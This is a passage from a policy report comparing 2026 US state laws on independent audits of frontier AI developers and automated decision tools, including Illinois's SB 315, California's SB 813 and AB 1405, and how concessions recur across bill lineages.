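Gounardes proposed audits again within two months of the amendment. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced on 15 May, would require every large developer to hire a third-party verifier each year. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework, which parts of the framework were too unclear to check, whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings. A summary would have to be published within 60 days. Violations would carry the existing fines of up to $1 million and $3 million.

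The proposal is more careful about independence than the March 2025 bill, which required little more than a third-party auditor who followed best practices. Under the proposal, developers could not make payment depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, only verifiers accredited by the DFS office could do the work. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers for a time afterwards.

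But the verifier would have less to examine than the auditor proposed in 2025, who would have checked compliance with the act, including the ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. Under S 10373, the verifier would mostly check the developer against its own framework, so a company with weak commitments could pass. The bill does not try to restore the ban, the cost test or the whistleblower section.

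FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. New York's two-year session ends with 2026, so unless the bill passes this month, Gounardes will have to reintroduce it. Hochul may be more receptive to stricter rules than she was in 2025. According to Spangler, she said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. But the act's rulemaking section mentions only reporting and publication, so a shutdown requirement would probably need a new law.

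## Illinois and the first audit mandate for frontier developers

About seven weeks after Gounardes proposed yearly audits in New York, Illinois became the first state to require them. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it repeats California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators in both states had dropped that requirement before the final votes. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework, and does not judge whether a model is safe to release.

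### Earlier bills, and a rival that limited liability

State Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, had proposed audits in 2025 in HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. The original text covered anyone who had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a single model. Each year, a "reputable third-party auditor" would have checked whether the developer had followed its safety protocol and pointed out any passages too unclear to check. In March 2025, Didech proposed counting a developer's spending on all its models over twelve months and having experts in both corporate compliance and AI safety take part in each audit. The bill did not become law.

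On 3 February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, introduced two bills. SB 3312 resembled California's law and included a public computing resource, ILCompute. Its official summary, in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), mentions no audits. SB 3261 was much stronger and included audits. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, barred large developers from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It also covered harm to children from chatbots. Didech introduced a House bill with the same title.

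A day later Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, "critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or a model's autonomous criminal conduct. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it:

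- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- had published a transparency report at release.

A developer that did not publish these documents would have lost the protection but paid no fine. The bill offered other ways to qualify for it, including an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate the developer's models.

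The shield would have mattered most in negligence cases. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen and 300 people died, the victims' families might argue that the developer had been negligent in its testing. Under SB 3444, a developer that had met the publication conditions would have escaped liability unless the families could prove recklessness or intent.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261. OpenAI argued that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Miller (2026) quotes in *It's just a bill* a Wired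 report that described SB 3444 as more extreme than bills OpenAI had supported before.

SB 3444 and SB 3312 both stalled on 22 May, when the Senate returned them to the committee that assigns bills. By then Edly-Allen had moved her effort to SB 315. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that the bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans. On 11 May 2026 she proposed replacing the bill's entire text. The new version combined SB 3312's title and California-style definitions with yearly audits. It left out SB 3261's child-safety rules and ban on risky models, as well as SB 3444's liability shield.

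### Who needs an audit, and from when

The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers. It defines these developers by training compute and by revenue in the previous calendar year, as California and New York do.

Qualifying frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. For example, a company that has already trained a frontier model and first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would start on 1 April. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028.

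The act has no general effective-date clause, so its rules on registration, incident reports, transparency reports and whistleblower protection take effect on the state's default date of 1 January 2027. Only the requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) gives 2028 as the date for the whole law and puts the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 million, but the statute sets it at $1 billion. The article also reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first qualified, but the amended RAISE Act requires none.

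Law firms have also made mistakes about New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, contrasts Illinois's definitions with New York's $100 million compute-cost test and 100-person harm threshold, but the March 2026 amendment removed both.

### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but they might not exclude one that also earns consulting fees from it, because the act does not define "financial interest". No state body approves or accredits auditors.

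The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The number of qualified firms may be small at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

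Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer can require them to work on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid them to take copies. An auditor who cannot keep copies will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes, although the developer may have good reason to worry about leaks.

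The report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve compliance;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest.

The statute limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries, misleading statements and redactions. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own procedure for handling incidents, but not whether it had reported them to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in another section. Levi and colleagues, like the law firm Latham & Watkins, describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini is more accurate in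 referring to the framework requirements.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

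Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit or failing to follow the framework is a violation. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but it would help the attorney general decide what to investigate, whereas California's attorney general receives no such report.

The penalties are small for these companies. A company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold would risk about 0.2% of its annual revenue by skipping its first audit and 0.6% by skipping another. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk 0.005% and then 0.015%. The embarrassment of publicly refusing a required audit may be a stronger deterrent.

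### A compliant developer with a dangerous model

A developer can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. For example, it might promise in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above 80%. If a model scores 75%, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and followed the rule. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether 80% was a sensible limit or whether the test measured the right skills.

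Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could carry out every step in its framework "and it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a "huge step forward" but wanted outside evaluators to assess the models' risks and judge when they are ready for release.

SB 3261 would have provided a standard for that judgment. It required each large developer to write a plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether the plan was good enough. Under SB 315, the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, such as setting risk thresholds and protecting model weights.

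The law also lost a useful check on vague promises. HB 3506 required auditors to report passages that were too unclear to test, as California's SB 53 did in July 2025, but SB 315 does not. Although auditors under SB 315 must explain their methods and may well mention unclear passages, a developer can still make an audit easier to pass by promising less.

### What changed in May 2026

Most of the visible bargaining happened within about two weeks. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 11 May, with the law Pritzker signed. Most of the changes were already in the second version, which she filed on 19 May.

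| Provision | 11 May | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| First frameworks and audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None listed | Demonstrated competence, with access to technical experts |
| Conflicts of interest | No specific rules | No financial interest, no payment by result |
| Security limits on auditors | None listed | Developer may restrict notes, copies and place of review |
| Faults to report | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations |
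| State's access to the report | Only redactions that federal law requires | Developer may also redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security |
| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days |
| Private lawsuits | Not mentioned | Act creates no right to sue |
| Registration and fees | None | Yes |
| Federal rules as a substitute | For incident reporting only | For the act as a whole, if the federal rules require equivalent audits |

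The attorney general's loss of access to the full report may matter more than the delay. Under the first version, the attorney general could have read almost the entire report on request. The final law lets the developer redact parts of both the state's copy and the public's. The attorney general might still obtain the full text in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to start one.

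The bar on private suits changed less, since the first version already reserved civil penalties for the attorney general. The new clause mainly prevents people from arguing that the act gives them an implied right to sue. Both versions leave existing legal remedies in place, so families harmed in a catastrophe could still bring an ordinary negligence case, which SB 3444 would have blocked for many of them.

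Other changes made the bill stricter. Clearer qualifications for auditors answered a complaint from industry, but they also make it harder for a developer to hire a sympathetic auditor who lacks expertise. The registration rules closely follow New York's, except that developers must renew annually rather than every two years.

SB 315 is weaker than HB 3506, the 2025 bill, in two respects. HB 3506 had no revenue test, so it would have required audits of a start-up that had little income but spent heavily on training. Under SB 315, as under New York's amended law, that start-up would have only the basic duties and face no civil penalty. SB 315 also lacks HB 3506's clause giving the attorney general express power to seek an injunction, including when a developer's activities posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

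### Support, and the missing standards

SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports, and the House 110 to 0. All five senators who voted no were Republicans. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* dates the final legislative text to 29 May, only 18 days after the frontier provisions first appeared in the bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The main objection on record came from TechNet, a trade group that counts OpenAI among its members and had opposed California's AB 1018. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Edly-Allen had filed the new rules on auditors' qualifications the day before, but they had not resolved TechNet's objection.

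TechNet had a point, because the law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term that American accountants use for audits of financial statements. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI, and the act does not tell any agency to write them. Two competent auditors might therefore disagree about whether the same lapse is material. The problem would be more serious if auditors had to certify that models were safe, but many of their checks are factual, such as whether the developer ran a promised test or published a report on time. The start date also leaves about 18 months after signing to develop standards, and other states' voluntary verification schemes may help.

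### Why it passed in Illinois

Because Illinois copied its main definitions from California, companies could reuse much of their existing paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects the law to require no significant new spending for more than a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the three states' shared template as a de facto national standard. OpenAI wanted something similar, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators in April that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

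Common definitions explain why the companies could accept most of the bill, but not why they accepted the audits, which neither of the other states required. The alternatives in Illinois probably made the audits easier to accept. Anthropic had already backed SB 3261, which combined audits with a ban on unreasonably risky models, so SB 315 was less demanding than a bill it already supported. OpenAI had backed a liability shield that drew strong criticism and was not advancing. Auditing promises that a company already makes in California was a fairly modest concession for a law both could support. Neither company is known to have given this as its reason.

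When Pritzker signed the bill, Didech cited a mass shooting inspired by AI, an attack using AI systems on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. These recent events may have made a vote against the bill harder to defend, but they did not produce the audit requirement, which Didech had proposed a year earlier and Edly-Allen had included in SB 3261 in February.

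The sponsors also did not have to give up the audits to avoid a veto, because Pritzker supported the bill. He signed SB 315 ten days after the legislature sent it to him, apparently without asking for changes, and said Congress should pass something similar. By contrast, Newsom had vetoed California's first frontier bill, and Hochul had demanded a weaker version of New York's before she would sign.

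The audit requirement may not last until 2028. In July 2026, Wilson Sonsini noted that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier laws, but thought Illinois's might be more open to a challenge because it requires audits. The act itself also allows a federal rule to replace the state's requirements, but only if that rule requires audits at least as strict. The legislature could also postpone or repeal the requirement before any audit takes place, much as Colorado postponed its duty of care and then repealed it.

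## Laws that set up auditors without requiring audits

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving the auditors. On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising expert AI assessors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires any company to hire an assessor or auditor. Connecticut has authorised a pilot programme similar to SB 813's scheme, and Virginia has only commissioned a study.

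### Fathom's model

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. In its model, the state approves private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to write safety standards, test AI systems against them and certify the ones that pass. Companies take part voluntarily, in return for some benefit. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom comparing IVOs to the board that sets American accounting standards and to LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. Fathom argues that such bodies can keep up with new technology better than fixed rules can.

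An early draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) gives a detailed example of how this could work. An applicant for a verifier's licence would name each risk it wanted to verify, define an acceptable level of that risk, and propose a measure, a target and a way to keep checking. For example, the target might be that a chatbot encourages self-harm in at most one of 100,000 test conversations. The state would license the applicant only for the risks where it found the plan adequate. If a verified system later caused the kind of harm the limit was meant to prevent, the verifier could lose its licence.

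Such a verifier would have a harder job than an auditor in Illinois, who checks whether a developer follows its own framework. It would also have more influence, because it would decide how much risk was acceptable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, warned that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

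### How SB 813 shrank

Senator Jerry McNerney, who also wrote the No Robo Bosses Act, changed SB 813 several times. No version required a company to seek verification.

| Version | Who approves verifiers | What verifiers do | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI systems | Certification is a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certify AI systems | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
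| January 2026 | New standards commission | Certify AI systems | None |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | Judge whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The original defence was very broad. In the Senate committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also noted that Fathom expected only a few organisations, including itself, to qualify as certifiers.

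McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that protected only developers. Under the wording in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence against it. Someone suing for negligence needs evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption may have given developers little protection.

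The January 2026 version dropped the presumption, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. This met the main objection from consumer lawyers and TechEquity, but it gave companies less reason to take part. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

In June, McNerney linked the bill to AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, supported the two as "complementary measures". *SB 813 (McNerney)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a seven-member commission that would have written two levels of standards, one for meeting state law and one for going well beyond it. CalChamber objected that no seven people could have the expertise to write standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity.

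Legislators removed the commission and both levels of standards later that summer. The Senate had passed the January version 31 to 7, and it approved the final version 37 to 0.

### What is left in SB 813

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives most of the work to the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. The criteria must cover applicants' technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they would assess. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

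An IVO must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. That rule does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient IVO.

The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO. If the agency takes until 2028 to finish its criteria, the first IVO reports will not be due before 2029, because IVOs have at least 12 months after designation to report.

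Developers gain little by hiring an IVO. The law gives certification no legal effect, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. The remaining benefit is that a company sued over harm can point to an audit that followed a recognised standard. The clause that provides for this mentions having had an audit but not passing it. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so the clause may change very little.

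### The auditor register

AB 1405 is stricter, but its duties fall on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The final version is broader than the 2025 version, which applied only to audits that a law or regulation required. A firm that a developer voluntarily hires to check its compliance with SB 53 will probably have to register, but the bill places no duties on a developer that hires no auditor.

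Auditors must tell the agency which laws they audit under, which standards they apply and what credentials they hold. The law requires their teams to be competent but does not require any particular qualification. The main rules on independence are:

- An auditor cannot have a financial, business or employment interest in the client that would be expected to impair its independence.
- It cannot audit its own work, such as a control system it designed for the client.
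- It cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Individual auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

The 2025 text also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, auditors can seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

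Under AB 1405, the audit report must give the results and the basis for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and list anything the auditor could not check. It must also state whether the client followed its own safety protocols, if these were within the audit's scope. The auditor has to give the report only to the client, which does not have to publish it, send it to the state or fix the problems. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general, but the bill sets no fine.

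The register may be expensive for a small profession. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the register cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors joined, annual fees would have to average $100,000 per auditor to cover it. The final version may cost less, but few auditors may join to share that cost if no one is required to hire them.

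### A study in Virginia and a pilot in Connecticut

Virginia's HB 797 and its Senate companion, SB 384, began in January 2026 as licensing schemes run by the state's information technology agency (VPAP, *SB384*, 2026; VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). Even the draft of HB 797 that set out the licensing rules did not require developers to use the verifiers.

The legislature replaced the scheme in HB 797 with a feasibility study. The governor then approved the bill on 8 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The enacted text, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to consider whether risks can be measured, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing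 is feasible. The study received $25,000, according to Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

The study was due on 1 November 2026, but no published copy is known as of early December.

Connecticut's SB 5 goes further. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), by the legislature's Office of Legislative Research (OLR), describes a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers. As in the Virginia draft, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measures. The department then signs an agreement with each verifier, setting the scope of its work and minimum auditing standards. Verifiers must share data with the attorney general and submit an annual report.

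Companies in the pilot can use verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the risks the verifier was approved to assess. They lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make the corrections it required. They cannot use verification as evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. These conditions give a company more reason to act on bad results than California's clause does.

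Some accounts make the California scheme sound further along than it is. A week after the signing, GovBuddy's summary still described the abandoned commission. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how IVOs can assess compliance with state law, but the statute does not require IVOs to do such audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", as California's expert panel had advised, but also calls the framework voluntary. The release describes the framework as the first in the nation, although Connecticut had enacted its pilot more than three months earlier. Neither state's scheme is operating yet.

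### A mandate for companion chatbots

California did enact an audit requirement that month. SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows private lawsuits. In July the Assembly committee described the bill as requiring an annual independent compliance audit. The attorney general would write professional standards for the auditors and could share certain audit findings with public prosecutors. The committee also noted that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI systems.

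Concern for children does not fully explain why this bill passed. Two chatbot bills in 2025, SB 243 and AB 1064, lost their audit requirements before they reached the governor. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

One likely reason is that SB 1119 required a public authority to set standards for auditors. Business groups including CalChamber and TechNet had complained that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional rules. The audits also cover only one kind of product, and some chatbot rules are easy to check, such as SB 243's requirement to give suicidal users information about crisis services. Illinois's mandate, signed in July, may have helped too, since California would no longer be the first state to adopt one.

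The chatbot audits could give California's registered auditors some guaranteed work. Because these audits check compliance with state law, the people who do them will probably have to register from 2029. AB 1405 does not delay audits that another law requires before then.

### First step or substitute

Supporters of the voluntary laws see them as preparation for mandates. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that they were a "first step" towards requiring more audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandates was the lack of rules about who could audit AI systems and how.

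Some evidence supports this view. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom asked state agencies for advice on mandatory verification. In Congress, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to use a federally licensed IVO twice a year, so Fathom's model can be combined with a mandate. In 2024, Anthropic wanted to experiment with testing before settling on standards, but by June 2026 it was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

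But the committee's conclusion relied on a letter in which business groups opposed AB 1405. The groups objected to audits because the profession had no rules, yet the bill would write some. They may have wanted different rules. TechNet, for example, preferred to build on the work of international standards bodies. Still, their opposition suggests that creating a profession will not be enough to win their support.

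Voluntary schemes could instead replace mandates. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praised the 2025 bill for managing risks without "heavy-handed regulation". The Senate Judiciary Committee criticized the same feature, arguing that SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for developers, whereas under SB 813 they would have had to do just enough to stay certified.

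The signed law is a weaker substitute for regulation than the 2025 bill, because it no longer offers developers legal protection. Opponents of mandatory audits could still use its timetable to argue that California should wait until the criteria are ready in 2028 or the register opens in 2029.

The next California bill to require audits of frontier developers will be a better test than the number of companies that volunteer of whether the voluntary laws lead to a mandate or substitute for one. A low number could mean that only a mandate will work, or that there are too few auditors to support one. If the bill relies on the new criteria and register, and business groups stop objecting to a lack of standards, the voluntary laws will have made a mandate easier to pass. They will have served as a substitute if opponents instead cite them as a reason to vote against the bill.

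Connecticut's pilot should provide some evidence about whether voluntary verification works. Evaluators may examine how many companies took part and whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm. Their report is due by 31 January 2029. How much the pilot shows will depend partly on which companies join and whether they disclose poor results. In New York City, some employers paid for bias audits of their hiring tools and then declined to publish them.

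Under Illinois law, large frontier developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's register of auditors opens. This will test whether an auditing profession has to exist before a state requires audits. If enough competent auditors appear to do the work, other states will have less reason to set up a voluntary scheme first.

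## Which concessions recur and which do not

Illinois kept yearly audits in a law that otherwise resembles California's and New York's, where legislators dropped the audits. Comparing whole lineages helps separate the concessions that recur from those that depended on one state's negotiations. Eight lineages have both an earlier and a later text, five on automated decisions and three on frontier models. The comparison leaves out Virginia's HB 2094, which is a single bill; New York City's Local Law 144, which changed through agency rules; and California's SB 813, which never placed a duty on AI companies.

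### Eight lineages side by side

Each cell gives the first version, the last version and the direction of change.

| Lineage | Scope trigger | Size threshold | Auditor mandate | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, automated decisions: AB 331 (2023) to AB 1018 (August 2026) | Purpose-built tools that are a "controlling factor", 11 headings → systems that make or facilitate a decision, 7 headings. Mixed | Under 25 staff exempt from assessments, unless the tool affects over 999 people a year → 25 or fewer exempt from corrections and appeals. Little change | None → none, after gaining and losing audits in between. No net change | Anyone affected could sue → attorney general only, 60-day cure. Weaker |
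| Colorado: SB 24-205 (2024) to SB 26-189 (2026) | Could alter the outcome, 8 areas → affects the outcome, 7 areas. Mostly narrower | Under 50 staff partly exempt → no exemption. Stricter | None → none. No change | Attorney general only → same, with a 60-day cure. Weaker |
| Connecticut: SB 2 (2024) to SB 5 (2026) | Controlling, then substantial, factor in 9 areas → employment only. Narrower | Under 50 staff partly exempt → no exemption known. Unclear | None → none. No change | Attorney general and complaints to a state commission → attorney general only. Weaker |
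| Texas: HB 1709 (2024) to HB 149 (2025) | High-risk systems → AI systems in general. Wider | Not compared | None → none. No change | Not compared |
| California, workplace: SB 7 (2025) to SB 947 (2026) | Nearly any use at work → discipline and dismissal based solely or primarily on an ADS. Narrower | None → none. No change | None → none. No change | Workers could sue → public enforcers only. Weaker |
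| California, frontier: SB 1047 (2024) to SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations, or equal performance → over 10^26 operations. Narrower | None → full duties only above $500 million in revenue. Narrower | Required in the vetoed text → none. Lost | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30% → up to $1 million. Weaker |
| New York, frontier: RAISE Act (March 2025 to March 2026) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model → over 10^26 operations at any cost. Mixed | Over $100 million in compute cost → over $500 million in revenue. Different companies | Yearly → none. Lost | Up to 5% of compute cost, then 15% → $1 million, then $3 million. Weaker |
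| Illinois, frontier: HB 3506 (2025) to SB 315 (2026) | At least $100 million spent training one model → over 10^26 operations. Mixed | The same $100 million → over $500 million in revenue. Different companies | Yearly → yearly from 2028. Kept | Express power to seek injunctions → no such express power. Weaker |

The most consistent change is weaker enforcement, which occurred in all seven lineages where the two versions can be compared. Some enforcement details became stricter, however. AB 1018's maximum penalty was higher than AB 331's, and SB 53 allows fines for violations that harm nobody, which the vetoed text of SB 1047 did not.

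Requirements for impact assessments and outside audits fared almost as badly. Four lineages required impact assessments at some point (California's broad bills, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas), and all four dropped them. Four required outside audits, and only Illinois kept them. California's broad bills dropped both, so six of the seven lineages that ever had either requirement dropped at least one entirely.

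Exemptions for small companies show no such trend. Colorado's disappeared, and California's broad bills ended close to where they had started.

Comparing only the first and last versions also misses some cases where legislators restored what they had conceded. In April 2024, AB 2930 applied only to tools that were a "controlling factor", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024), but by June it had the broader "substantial factor" test. AB 1018 later restored the areas that AB 2930 had lost, SB 53 briefly gained an audit requirement, and SB 947 briefly brought back a ban on behavioural predictions. Legislators often widen a bill when they reintroduce it or soon afterwards, then make concessions again near the final vote.

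Special treatment for industries that already have a regulator is a common concession that fits none of the four columns. Colorado's 2026 law exempts hospitals from most of its duties. California legislators made a similar change to AB 1018 on 21 August, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The tracker still lists the association as opposing the bill through a coalition. Like Colorado's law, AB 1018's final text, in CalMatters, also let lenders rely on federal credit notices and schools rely on their existing procedures for student records.

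### One hiring tool under ten texts

Suppose 100 people apply for a job at a company with 200 employees. The company uses a vendor's AI hiring software to rank all the applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top ten applications. Ana ranks 60th, so nobody reads hers. Ben ranks seventh, and the recruiter reads his application and turns him down.

| Text and test | Ana, ranked 60th | Ben, ranked 7th |
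|---|---|---|
| AB 331, 2023: "controlling factor" | Probably covered | Arguable |
| Colorado, 2024, and AB 2930, June 2024: could alter the outcome | Covered | Covered |
| Virginia's HB 2094, 2025: "principal basis" | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| New York City's rule: sole, heaviest or overriding factor | Covered | Covered, because the audit and notice concern the tool |
| Texas, 2025: intentional discrimination | Protected only if someone meant to discriminate | Same |
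| Colorado, 2026: "materially influence" | Covered | Depends on the final rules |
| Connecticut, 2026: meaningfully alters the outcome | Covered | Probably covered |
| AB 1018, August 2026: facilitates a decision with an adverse outcome | Covered, perhaps without a notice afterwards | Same |
| SB 947, 2026: discipline or dismissal | Not covered | Not covered |

Ana has a strong claim to coverage under most of these tests because no human took part in rejecting her. Ben's claim is weaker because tests that give weight to human judgment tend not to cover him, even though the recruiter may have seen his rank before reading his application.

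Virginia's bill is the exception for Ana. Her rejection met the "principal basis" requirement because no human reviewed it, but the text in AGORA excluded people acting in an employment context. It also excluded systems that perform "a preparatory task to an assessment", and a vendor could have argued that drawing up a shortlist is such a task.

Job applicants who are still covered have weaker protections. Colorado's 2026 law no longer requires employers to assess their AI tools for discrimination or to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In Connecticut, applicants get notice beforehand but have no clear right to an explanation afterwards.

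AB 1018 might have left her with even less information, because it exempted sorting résumés by genuine job requirements. She could still have corrected her data and appealed. But unless she followed up on a general notice, she might never have learned that software was the reason nobody read her application.

Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025), the abandoned package of amendments, would have allowed appeals only against decisions that were neither time-limited nor competitive. Hiring is competitive, so Ana and Ben probably could not have appealed. The 2026 law has no such exclusion.

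These results only partly support the idea that triggers move from the system to the decision and then to the adverse outcome. In 2024, the Colorado General Assembly had already defined high-risk systems by their role in consequential decisions and limited explanations, corrections and appeals to adverse decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a shift from "high-risk" systems to technology used in consequential decisions, but the main change in 2026 was the removal of duties that applied whatever the outcome, such as impact assessments.

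AB 1018 adopted the adverse-outcome condition as a new limit, but its definition is nearly identical to Colorado's. Both texts refer to terms likely to "materially limit, delay, or effectively deny" access, and the main difference is that California wrote "natural person" where Colorado wrote "consumer". The two bills therefore show one drafting choice being copied rather than two separate choices. Texas moved in the opposite direction, from high-risk systems to AI systems in general. Connecticut requires notice before the outcome is known, so its requirement can't depend on an adverse outcome.

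### Three developers under the frontier definitions

The changes in the frontier definitions are easier to see with three invented companies, each of which has trained one large model:

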